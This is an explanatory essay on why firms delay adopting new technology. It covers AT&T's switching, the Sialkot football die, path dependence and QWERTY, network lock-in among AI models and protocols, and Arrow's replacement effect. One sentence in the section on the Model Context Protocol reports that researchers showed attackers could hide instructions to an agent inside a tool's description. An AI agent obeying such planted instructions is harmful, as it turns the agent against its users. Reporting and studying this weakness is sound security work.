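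Feigenbaum and Gross capture the problem in a small model. A firm carries out several activities, each of which uses its own task and one shared task, such as connecting calls. Let *α* be the saving from automating both tasks in an activity and *β* the saving when the two tasks use matching technology, whether manual or automatic. The cost of an activity, relative to a benchmark of 1, is then:

- 1 − *β* if both tasks are manual
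- 1 − *α*/2 if only the shared task is automatic
- 1 − *α* − *β* if both are automatic

With *α* at 0.2 and *β* at 0.15, automating only the shared task raises the firm's cost from 0.85 to 0.90, even though the machine does that task more cheaply than people do. Automating everything cuts the cost by almost a quarter, to 0.65, but a firm with 12 activities then has to pay for 13 changes instead of one. Whenever *β* is greater than *α*/2, a firm does better to wait than to automate the shared task alone. It will automate only once the technology is good enough, or the market large enough, to justify changing everything.

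The size of the market explains much of the remaining delay. A network with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. Manual switching became unmanageable in big cities but worked well in small towns, where a machine would have saved little. By 1940, AT&T and other companies had at least partly automated switching in 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study, 31% of those ranked from 101 to 500 and 7% of the smaller ones.

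AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and a company with more rivals might have automated faster. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that its regulated monopoly was the main reason for the delay, because regulation rewarded AT&T for investing in equipment and because state-run telephone services were just as slow. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But neither case shows how quickly companies in a competitive market would have automated.

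After a city switched to dialling, the number of operators fell by nearly half, but AT&T's engineers had predicted a fall of 70% to 80%. Some operators still handled long-distance calls and enquiries, and telephone companies hired more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. A manager who counted only operators' wages would have overestimated the saving.

### A cheaper way to cut footballs

Firms sometimes fail to reorganise, even when it would cost little, because the people who would have to change their work would lose by it. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, found this in Sialkot, Pakistan, where about 135 firms make 30 million footballs a year. Workers cut pentagons and hexagons from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. The research team designed a die that fits more pentagons on each sheet. It lowered total costs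 by about 1%, a useful saving in an industry with profit margins of 8%, and required hardly any other changes.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random. Fifteen months later only five of them had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. The most common reason the others gave was that employees resisted it. More than 90% of the firms paid cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed cutters down, at least while they were learning, so a cutter who used it would save the owner leather but lose part of his own pay. Some cutters told owners that the die didn't work well. One large firm that paid its cutters a monthly salary and a bonus bought 40 of the dies, though it had received nothing from the researchers.

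The researchers then ran a second experiment with the 31 firms from the original group still in business. At about half of these firms, they offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, roughly a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die. The other firms got a reminder of the die's benefits. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 where workers were offered the payment had adopted it, and none of the 13 that got a reminder had.

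The typical firm could save about $413 a month with the die, so an owner could have made both payments himself and recovered the money within three weeks. Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners either didn't think of changing how they paid workers or found it too much trouble for a 1% saving. The sample is small, but the result holds in statistical tests designed for small samples. The payment compensated the cutters, but it also informed the owner, because the demonstration let him see the die working. Owners hadn't known that it worked, partly because their cutters had a reason to keep this from them.

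A modest change in payoffs altered who used the die, even though the die was no better in the second experiment than in the first. The delay is therefore an unusually clear case of incentives constraining the adoption of a technology, and money could quickly end it.

Office workers who use AI may be in a similar position to the cutters. Someone who finishes a report in half the time has good reason not to mention it if they expect a heavier workload or a smaller team as a result. This could help explain why workers report much more use of AI than their firms do, and why the hours they save are hard to find in company results. Nobody has yet run an equivalent of the Sialkot experiment in offices, paying staff to reveal and share what AI saves them.

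### What AI has earned its users so far

Company accounts should show whether AI pays, but the evidence from 2026 is limited. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined the annual reports that America's largest listed companies file with the financial regulator, where materially false statements are illegal. It used an OpenAI model to score each firm's passages about AI from 1 (no adoption) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). In 2025, 21% of the firms scored 4 or 5, up from 5% in 2022, and two-thirds of those firms were in technology.

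Profit margins followed a J-curve as AI adoption deepened, with the higher margins at firms that used AI in production or throughout the business. Yu and colleagues found no link between adoption and either capital spending or productivity, which they measured as revenue per employee. They caution that none of these results shows cause and effect.

That caution is warranted. A firm could score 5 only if it described AI as central to its strategy and financial performance, so firms that already made money from AI were more likely to reach the top of the scale. The scale also mixes firms that sell AI with firms that use it. All of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies except Apple have scored 5 since 2023, but Nvidia's profits from selling AI chips are weak evidence of whether an insurer gains by buying AI. This J-curve also relates profits to depth of adoption, while the one Brynjolfsson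 and colleagues describe tracks productivity over time.

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that productivity at American manufacturers fell after they adopted AI and recovered later. The early losses were larger at older firms. The data end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so the findings concern systems that were harder to install than a chatbot.

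Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, reached a much bleaker conclusion in the autumn of 2026. He wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology (Peck, 2026, *AI's anti-change agents*). His evidence was that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at S&P 500 companies outside the Magnificent Seven.

Average profit margins would be flat if AI didn't pay, but also if few firms had adopted it in earnest. The figures from Yu and colleagues imply that no more than about one in seven firms outside technology scored 4 or 5 in 2025. If AI had raised those firms' profit margins by a full percentage point, the average for all firms outside technology would have risen by about a seventh of a point, too little to notice among the other influences on profits. Competition could also keep gains out of profits by forcing firms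 to lower their prices. Slok's data and the earlier survey, in which nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity, do rule out a large and widespread increase in profits so far. But they can't show what happened at the firms that reorganised.

Executives' accounts point to the same gap between having a tool and changing a firm. At a private dinner that Axios attended, one participant described inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the money had bought. Brian Elliott, who works for a consultancy, told Peck that individuals report being more productive but that their companies, or even departments, see hardly any results. Programmers now write code faster, for instance, but companies take as long as before to decide what to do with it. Consultants are paid to reorganise firms, so they have an interest in saying that firms need it. Anthropic would rather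 sell AI without this obstacle, but it listed "the natural resistance to change within organizations" among the risks in its filing to go public.

Liability also holds some firms back. Rob Hornby, who co-runs the consultancy AlixPartners, said companies that might be liable for an agent's mistakes are simply stopping. A bank, for example, might have to pay if an agent used a customer's account to buy something the customer didn't want. Waiting can be sensible in such cases. Yu and colleagues cite a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which gradual adoption is best when a technology might do serious harm, because society learns about the danger before every industry depends on it.

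### Whether AI can avoid the delay

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread only as fast as organisations can change. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption, in which people and firms change their habits, rules and structures. A hospital cannot rewrite its procedures every few months, even if laboratories release better models that often. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They think some of the necessary knowledge comes only from using a system in real conditions, where safety limits how fast anyone can experiment.

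Electrification is weaker evidence about how firms will adopt AI than it may seem, because much of its delay came from buildings and machines that were too valuable to scrap. A law firm that adopts AI has no comparable equipment to write off. Its obstacles are partners who charge by the hour, files in inconsistent formats and junior lawyers who learn by doing the work that AI would take over. AT&T's history is a closer match because many of its obstacles lay in billing, training and customers' habits. The Sialkot experiment also shows that a conflict over pay can block a technology that needs almost no new equipment.

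Critics reply that people can use AI without waiting for their organisations to change. Scott Alexander and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots in serious work, regardless of their employers' plans. Worker surveys support this. But executives' accounts suggest that such use can save individuals time for years without changing what the firm produces.

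A more far-reaching reply is that AI could integrate itself into firms. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that an AI as capable as a human employee would spread very quickly, because it could read a company's messages and documents within minutes, whereas a new recruit takes months to learn the job. Firms regularly hire people without reorganising around each one. On this view, adoption is slow mainly because the models still lack abilities that employees have.

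In terms of the AT&T model, an agent that fits in like an employee has no mismatch to overcome, because it can work with whatever methods the firm already uses. Feigenbaum and Gross point to technologies that spread fast for similar reasons. Hybrid seed corn needed no dramatic change in farming, and antibiotics needed no significant change in medical practice. An agent could also do much of the tedious part of reorganisation, such as converting old records or writing software to connect systems. MIT FutureTech's *Real reasons AI gains are slow* (2026) quotes Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the S&P 500 study, comparing this work to the last mile of a broadband network, which is by far the most expensive. If agents make this work cheap, the delay for AI could be much shorter than it was for electricity.

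They would have less effect on obstacles that are really disagreements. An agent can draft a new pay scheme, but the owner has to offer it and the staff have to believe that he will keep to it. An agent also can't take on a bank's legal liability or decide which department loses its budget. Peck reports little doubt that AI has changed software development, which has relatively few of these problems because programmers can test much of the output themselves and undo a mistake before customers see it. Comparing the time and money that similar firms spend on putting successive generations of agents to work would be one way to judge Patel's argument. If better agents do their own integration, both should fall sharply, even in firms that have not changed how they manage people.

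New firms might avoid reorganisation by building around AI from the start. In the factory example, the newcomer chose electricity, while the established owner was right to keep his steam plant. Devine's account of who first bought unit drive fits this pattern, as does McElheran and colleagues' finding that older manufacturers had larger losses. An established firm may also hesitate because the new way of working would destroy profits it already earns.

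But new firms need time to grow. If they begin with 2% of sales in an industry of constant size, and their sales grow by 30% a year, they take about 12 years to reach half of the market. If their sales double every year, they take less than five. Software companies have sometimes grown that fast, but a new hospital or bank first needs buildings or capital, licences and the trust of its customers.

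After Alexander Graham Bell's original patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the telephone market, and a handful installed Strowger's automatic switches well before AT&T did. Some used them in small rural exchanges, where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night. Their head start did not make automatic switching the national standard. AT&T bought many of the independents and refused to connect its customers to those that stayed outside its network, and by 1932 it served nearly 80% of American telephones.

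## How network effects lock in a technology

AT&T's refusal to connect outsiders was a powerful threat because a telephone is worth more when it reaches more people. A technology has a *network effect* when each user gains as more people use it. Network effects can produce *lock-in*, a state in which no user gains by switching alone, even if all might gain by switching together. A firm that is willing to reorganise may therefore keep an old technology because its customers and suppliers still use it.

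### Arthur's model

Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) showed how chance can decide which of two technologies takes over a market. Four leading journals turned the paper down over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. It was published in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

In the model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and permanently choose technology A or B. Half of them naturally prefer A, and get a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B. For the other half, the payoffs are reversed. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its payoff.

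Suppose the first buyer prefers A and the next four prefer B. If another buyer who prefers A comes along, A is worth 10 + 1 = 11 and B is worth 8 + 4 = 12, so this buyer chooses B too. In general, with *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> earlier adopters, people who prefer A choose B when

8 + *n*<sub>B</sub> > 10 + *n*<sub>A</sub>, or *n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub> > 2.

Once either technology leads by 3, every later buyer chooses it. Until then, each buyer is equally likely to choose A or B, and it takes nine buyers on average for one of them to get 3 ahead. A and B start with an equal chance of winning, but the first purchase makes the odds two to one in favour of the technology that person bought.

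If a technology's payoff fell as more people used it, buyers would gradually move to the less-used one and the two would share the market. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites.

A small subsidy can change the outcome only if it comes early. A subsidy of just over 1 is enough to win back a buyer who prefers A when B is 3 ahead, but the subsidy must exceed 48 when B is 50 ahead.

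### When the worse technology wins

Neither outcome is worse than the other, since each technology disappoints a different half of the buyers. The market can reach a worse outcome only if one technology is better than the other when many people use it but worse when few do. Arthur's second example has this feature. All buyers have the same tastes, and the payoffs rise with every ten adopters.

| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
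|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first buyer chooses A, which gives a return of 10 compared with 4 from B, and every later buyer does the same. A hundred buyers get a total return of 1,450 from A, but they would have got 1,750 if they had all chosen B. This outcome doesn't depend on chance, because A wins whatever order the buyers arrive in. B would improve if enough people adopted it, but no buyer has a reason to choose it while it is still worse than A.

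Liebowitz and Margolis, two economists who doubt that markets often make such mistakes, reply in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that the owner of B would have a reason to pay early buyers to choose it. On the figures in the table, the owner could make B as attractive as A by paying the first ten buyers 6 each and the next ten 3 each, at a total cost of 90. Together, later buyers would gain up to 840 more from B than from an unused A, so the owner could recover the 90 by charging them for B.

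This remedy requires an owner who can raise the money, keep imitators out and foresee how good B will become. The economic historian Puffert points out that such foresight is usually missing with a new technology. If everyone, including B's owner, expects A to stay ahead, nobody will pay to promote B. So the worse technology can win, but a network effect and bad luck alone are not enough.

### Waiting for someone else to move

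Users may stay with an old technology even when everyone knows that a new one is better. Suppose two hospitals exchange patient records through an old system. Each would gain $4 million if both moved to a new one, but a hospital that moved alone would lose $6 million. Each would follow if the other moved first, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other would do the same. Moving first therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × $4 million − 0.5 × $6 million = −$1 million, so both hospitals wait and each misses a gain of $4 million.

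Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner named this *excess inertia* in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). It depends on uncertainty about what others want. In the example, a hospital that put the chance above 60% would move first, and if both were certain, the problem would disappear. A frank conversation might be enough, but it would help less if one hospital preferred the old system, because that hospital could discourage the other by announcing that it would never change.

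Farrell and Saloner showed in a later paper that network effects can make adoption too fast as well as too slow. New users may adopt a new technology and leave owners of the old one stranded, even when those owners lose more than the new users gain.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The standard example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession, and the typist couldn't see the damage without lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington finished the layout in 1873.

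David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the QWERTY layout won because of timing. America had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the beginning of the 1880s. Some rival machines had no typebars to jam, and their "Ideal" keyboard had a home row of ten letters, DHIATENSOR, that could spell over 70% of English words. But when touch typing arrived late in the 1880s, its teachers designed it for Remington's QWERTY keyboard.

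Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. Employers had little reason to teach a better layout to typists who might leave. Manufacturers adopted QWERTY because they could change their keyboards cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits. David dates the lock-in to the mid-1890s, when better machines had already removed the original reason for the layout.

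David also maintained that a much better keyboard was available, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented in 1932. He cited U.S. Navy experiments in which the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

### The attack on the typing evidence

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001) reviews its objections to the studies favoring Dvorak's rival keyboard. Dvorak's 1936 book compared students of different ages and abilities, without control groups. The Navy's 1944 study had serious methodological flaws. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was then the Navy's leading expert on time and motion and probably helped run the study.

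A 1956 test by Earle Strong for the U.S. government gave the opposite result. Typists needed 100 hours of training on Dvorak's layout to regain their old speed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Dvorak keyboard layout*. Strong then trained them further alongside an equally able group who practised on QWERTY, and found no advantage for Dvorak. Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout* reports that Dvorak's supporters contest that study too, and accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong.

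Better evidence suggests that Dvorak has only a small advantage. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put it at 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimated about 10%. If retraining takes 100 hours and raises speed by 5%, a typist recovers the time after 2,000 hours of typing. That is about a year for someone who types all day and eight years for someone who types for an hour each working day. Switching could therefore have been worthwhile for a professional with a long career ahead, but an employer whose typists often left would have lost money on it.

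People can now change the keyboard layout in their computer's settings, so someone who mostly uses one machine can switch without waiting for anyone else, but very few do. The effort of relearning and the small benefit explain this better than a coordination failure does, although the network effect may have been much stronger when typists had to use whatever machine the office owned.

### Three meanings of path dependence

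Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the dispute confuses three claims about path dependence, which the evidence on car patents has already illustrated. They distinguish them by degree:

- In *first-degree* path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when a country settles on driving on the left.
- In *second-degree* path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known better when they made it.
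- In *third-degree* path dependence, people choose or keep an inferior technology although a better outcome is known and worth the full cost of reaching it.

In their view, only a third-degree case is a market failure, and they know of no convincing example. Laboratory evidence supports their doubts. In experiments published in 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no case of people staying with an inferior product, as Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts. But unlike typists, the participants had not spent years learning to use the product.

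David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, replied that path dependence would matter even if it never caused inefficiency, because it also affects who wins and how industries develop. He thought the burden of proof should fall on critics who say the market chose the best option, because economic theory gives no assurance that a market with strong network effects will do so. He also rejected the argument that firms would have switched if a better keyboard existed, because what is profitable for one firm, given the history it has inherited, may differ from what would have been best for everyone.

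David added that the cost of a poor standard includes everything people spend to make it tolerable. His example was storing years as two digits in computer programs, which he expected to cost $300 billion to correct before 2000. Each repair was worth making by then, but that doesn't justify the original choice.

David is right that, because of network effects, we can't presume that the market chose the best technology. But this doesn't show that it chose badly, and the typing tests don't show a large loss from QWERTY. His explanation of how QWERTY won has held up better than his claim about the resulting loss. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but Puffert notes that they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so when QWERTY was taking over.

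### Videocassettes and nuclear reactors

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had almost no competition in the American home market for two years. Its rival JVC developed VHS, which used a larger cassette. Sony thought buyers would want a cassette the size of a paperback, while JVC and its parent company, Matsushita, thought they would want to record a whole film. When the American company RCA started selling VHS machines in the summer of 1977, it advertised four hours of recording for $1,000, and VHS outsold Betamax within months. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

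Liebowitz and Margolis show that the evidence is against the common story that VHS beat Betamax, a better product, through luck. In four reviews, *Consumer Reports* preferred the VHS picture twice and the Betamax picture once, and saw no difference once. Betamax also had the early lead that is supposed to decide such contests, but VHS overtook it because buyers wanted its longer playing time.

Network effects still influenced how the contest ended. A 1992 study by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, as summarised by Puffert, found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. Video rental shops became important only after VHS was well ahead. They then made a minority format hard to sustain, which can explain why Betamax disappeared altogether but not why it fell behind.

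Nuclear power is a stronger candidate for lock-in to a worse technology. Most of the world's reactors use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this *light-water* design won because the United States had already developed it for submarines. During the Cold War, the government wanted to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear energy quickly, and adapting a submarine reactor was the fastest way. Engineers then gained so much experience with light water that it remained the sensible choice for each new plant.

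Cowan believed that other designs might have been better if they had received as much development. His case resembles Arthur's second table, with added support from a government that valued speed more than cheap electricity. But nobody can observe how good the alternatives would have become, which unavoidably weakens his case. If the planners of the 1950s couldn't have known either, Liebowitz and Margolis would class the result as second-degree path dependence, even if it left consumers with higher electricity bills.

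### How Southern railways changed gauge

British coal wagons are the closest example of the kind of failure that Liebowitz and Margolis doubt exists. The wagons were small and outdated, and most belonged to collieries rather than railways. In research Puffert describes, Peter Scott calculated that modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of 24% a year. But a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the law required it to carry them at set rates or compensate their owners. The small wagons survived until the government nationalised the coal and railway industries after the Second World War.

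Railways in the American South escaped a similar trap without a government takeover. Most of their tracks were 5 feet wide, while the standard elsewhere was 4 feet 8½ inches. When freight crossed between the regions, railways had to move it to different cars or change the cars' wheels. No line wanted to convert alone, since it would have cut itself off from its Southern neighbours.

On 31 May and 1 June 1886, the Southern companies together converted about 13,000 miles of track. Crews had driven many of the new spikes beforehand, so they mainly had to move one rail three inches inwards. This made the track 4 feet 9 inches wide, close enough to the standard gauge for the same trains to run on both.

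Daniel Gross studied the results of the conversion in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (2020), using freight records from a cartel of Southern railways and steamship lines. A large share of the traffic moved from ships to railways, but neither freight rates nor total shipments changed. The railways captured most of the gain, though their customers got a more convenient service. In an earlier version of the paper, Gross estimated that without the cartel the railways would have passed on about 70% of their savings, and trade on the routes he studied would have grown by 20%.

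The cartel was probably part of the reason the railways could change gauge. It gave them a place to agree on a date, and because it kept prices up, each company could expect to keep what it gained. Competition would have been better for customers after the change but might have made the change harder to arrange. The costs were also modest. By contrast, Spain, which has a wider gauge than France, has put off a conversion estimated to cost $5 billion.

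### Old standards that AI has to work with

Many ordinary business arrangements are locked in to some degree. Suppose a haulage firm wants an AI agent to settle its accounts. This would be easiest if every customer sent invoices in the same machine-readable format, but a customer who adopts a new format for one haulage firm must keep the old one for everyone else. So even if the firm redesigns its own office, it may still receive scanned forms.

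Language models weaken this obstacle because they can read scanned forms. They act as what economists call a *gateway technology*, which connects incompatible systems. An earlier example is the exchangeable wheels that let American freight cars run on tracks of different widths. A gateway lets people use a new technology before everyone has agreed on a standard, but it also makes the old standard easier to keep using. AI may therefore spread faster than electronic invoicing did and keep scanned forms in use for longer.

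AI can also make it cheaper to replace old software. *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (2025) describes 39 code migrations that three developers carried out over a year, mostly to replace one type of identification number with a longer one. AI wrote about three-quarters of the code changes, and by the developers' own estimate the work took half as long as it would have by hand. Google owned all the code, however. A bank whose system exchanges data with hundreds of other organizations would still need their agreement to replace it, no matter how quickly AI could rewrite the bank's own programs.

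### How easily customers switch between models

A chatbot has much weaker network effects than a telephone. An accountant who uses Claude can send work to a client who uses ChatGPT, and neither needs to know which chatbot the other uses. Customers stay with a supplier mostly because of the time they have put into using it. They write instructions that suit one model, test their software with it and build up a history of conversations. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

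Firms seem to change supplier less often than that weak network effect would suggest. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Only 11% had switched supplier in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models had fallen from 50% to 25% since 2023, and that Anthropic, in which Menlo is an investor, had overtaken OpenAI.

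These findings are compatible because the market was growing so fast. If total spending doubles and all the new money goes to other suppliers, a supplier's share halves even if it keeps all its customers. In Arthur's model, too, buyers never switch, and technologies compete for the buyers who have yet to choose. Low switching is therefore weak evidence of lock-in while most of the spending is still to come.

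Many firms also avoid depending on one supplier. Andreessen Horowitz, another investor in AI companies, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Some said switching was becoming harder as they built agents, because changing the model can disrupt every later step of a long task. Even so, some companies moved work to cheaper models during the budget overruns of 2026.

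### Common protocols for agents

An AI agent is of little use to a firm unless it can reach the firm's files, calendar and databases. If each connector works with only one model and one tool, connecting five models to 200 tools takes 1,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each model and each tool needs only one, for a total of 205. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol for this purpose in November 2024 and let anyone use it for free. Its rival OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced its support in April.

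In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. OpenAI and the payments company Block helped set up the new foundation. By then Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public servers that offered tools through the protocol. Standards for communication between agents developed in much the same way. Google launched its Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June. IBM merged a competing protocol into Agent2Agent that summer.

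Suppliers thus avoided a format war like the one between VHS and Betamax, probably because each had more to gain from a larger supply of tools than from owning the protocol. A common protocol makes it easier for a firm to change models, because it can keep the existing connections to its data. But each new tool that relies on the protocol makes it harder to replace.

Developers who agree on a standard early also have to discover its faults while they are using it. The first version of the Model Context Protocol had no standard way for a remote server to check who was entitled to use it. Its designers added one in March 2025 and revised it in June. Security researchers also showed that an attacker could hide instructions to an agent in a tool's description. Repairing a widely used protocol is the kind of expense David wanted economists to count.

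### Chips, model designs and programming languages

Nvidia released CUDA, its system for programming graphics chips, in 2007. CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips, so the software researchers wrote for it made those chips more useful to later researchers. Unlike QWERTY, CUDA has an owner that profits from it and keeps investing to protect it.

Whether a customer can switch chipmakers depends largely on its size. Suppose another maker's chips would cut computing costs by 20%, but adapting the software would cost $50 million. Switching would save money only if the company spent more than $250 million on computing. The largest developers do buy from several makers. Anthropic, which also uses chips from Amazon and Nvidia, announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's chips. In the same month, OpenAI agreed to buy chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Smaller users can benefit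 from cheaper chips without rewriting their software if they rent models that already run on them.

Chips can in turn favour some kinds of AI over others. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, regardless of its merits. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since 2017, processes a whole passage at once during training, which suits graphics chips very well. A design that needed different hardware would start where B does in Arthur's second table, with a low payoff and nobody to share the cost of improving it.

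Developers have some of the foresight that typewriter buyers lacked, because they can test a new design on a small model before they commit to a large one. They can also change part of a design and keep the rest. A transformer's attention layers compare each word with the others. In 2025 the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot released models that replaced about three-quarters of these layers with alternatives that need less computation. The models still run on ordinary graphics chips. They suggest that lock-in is weak for changes that fit the existing hardware, but they provide little evidence about designs that don't.

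Coding agents may further entrench the tools programmers already use. Twist, Zhang and colleagues found in *LLMs Love Python* (2025) that models chose Python for 90% to 97% of benchmark tasks that any language could have handled. When asked to start projects for which Python was a poor choice, the models still used it 58% of the time. Models learn from existing code, so they give better help with a popular language, which gives people another reason to use it. They would have little code to learn from in a new language, so its designers might have to pay for examples, much as the owner of B had to pay the first buyers.

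## How competition delays or speeds adoption

A company that sells an established technology is often best able to build its replacement, because it already has the engineers and customers. But a successful new product would take sales from the old one, so the company would gain less from it than a newcomer would. Whether it goes ahead anyway depends largely on what it expects its rivals to do.

### Arrow's replacement effect

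The economist Kenneth Arrow described this difference in 1962. An incumbent has a weaker incentive to innovate when the innovation would destroy profits it already earns, which is called the *replacement effect*. Suppose an incumbent earns $60 million a year from an old product, and developing a new one costs the equivalent of $50 million a year. The figures below are invented and show yearly profits before subtracting the development cost.

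| | Nobody launches | Only the incumbent launches | Only the newcomer launches | Both launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $60m | $100m | $15m | $35m |
| Newcomer | $0 | $0 | $55m | $30m |

If the incumbent expects no rival, launching the new product raises its profit by $40 million, which doesn't cover the cost. The newcomer would earn $55 million from the same product, so it launches.

The incumbent's choice changes if it expects the newcomer to enter. By launching first, it can keep the newcomer out, because $30 million wouldn't cover the newcomer's costs. The incumbent then keeps $50 million after development costs, compared with $15 million if it lets the newcomer in. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed this motive to *pre-empt* a rival.

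Pre-emption works only if moving first deters the rival. If the newcomer could develop the product for $20 million, it would launch even if the incumbent moved first. The incumbent would then be better off keeping its $15 million than spending $50 million to earn $35 million. In theory, then, competition can lead an incumbent to adopt sooner or to keep waiting.

### Christensen's account of disruption

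Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, gave a different reason for delay. He studied makers of computer disk drives because their products, like the fruit flies geneticists study, had short generations. Between the late 1970s and the mid-1980s, the industry introduced 8-inch, 5.25-inch and then 3.5-inch drives.

The leading makers of the older 14-inch drives sold them to mainframe manufacturers, who wanted more storage. The first 8-inch drives held too little for a mainframe but suited smaller computers, so new companies sold them for those machines. The capacity of 8-inch drives then grew faster than mainframe users' needs, until the new companies could take the mainframe market too. Two-thirds of the companies that made 14-inch drives never sold an 8-inch model.

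Christensen called technologies *disruptive* if they start out worse by the standards of an industry's main customers but are cheaper, smaller or simpler. In his view, managers who ignored them were following sensible advice to listen to their best customers and invest where profits were highest. These incumbents hesitate because their customers don't want the new product yet, whereas under the replacement effect an incumbent hesitates even though its customers would buy it.

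Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation became very popular among managers, but the evidence for it is thin. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh consulted experts on 77 cases from two of Christensen's books. Only seven had all four features the theory requires. In many of the others, the incumbent either could not have responded or did not fail.

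*The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, a critical review, adds that Christensen and his co-authors never tested the theory's predictions quantitatively, and that other scholars who re-examined disk drives found evidence against it. The theory was built on the disk drive industry and should at least hold there, so this criticism is more damaging than exceptions in other industries.

### What held back the disk-drive makers

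Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to measure how much of the incumbents' delay came from each motive. He studied disk-drive manufacturers from 1981 to 1998, when the industry moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. In his model, a maker of the old drives decides each year whether to leave the industry, carry on as before or pay to start making the new ones. Other firms decide whether to enter. Each firm takes into account that its future profits will depend on how many rivals make each kind of drive.

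Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between the two sizes, which determines how much sales of the new drives *cannibalise*, or eat into, sales of the old ones. He then inferred what moving to the new drives cost firms from the dates when they moved. With these estimates, he could change one motive at a time and calculate when incumbents would have moved.

Incumbents were slower than entrants to adopt the new drives, even though they had a strong motive to pre-empt their rivals and could develop the drives much more cheaply. In a 2013 draft, Igami attributed at least 51% of this gap in timing to cannibalisation.

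This result supports Arrow's explanation and weakens the view that incumbents were simply less able. It depends on the assumption that firms calculated their future profits correctly. If some managers delayed out of habit, their delay would appear in the model as the effect of one of its other causes. The study covers only one product change in one industry, so the 51% doesn't carry over to AI.

Google's caution with chatbots looks like a case of the replacement effect, though concern for its reputation could also explain it. Its researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and it announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021, but it did not open a chatbot to the public until March 2023, almost four months after ChatGPT appeared. Search advertising brought in more than half of Google's revenue, and a direct answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links.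 Early chatbots also made many mistakes, which could have hurt Google's reputation. Its haste after ChatGPT appeared fits pre-emption.

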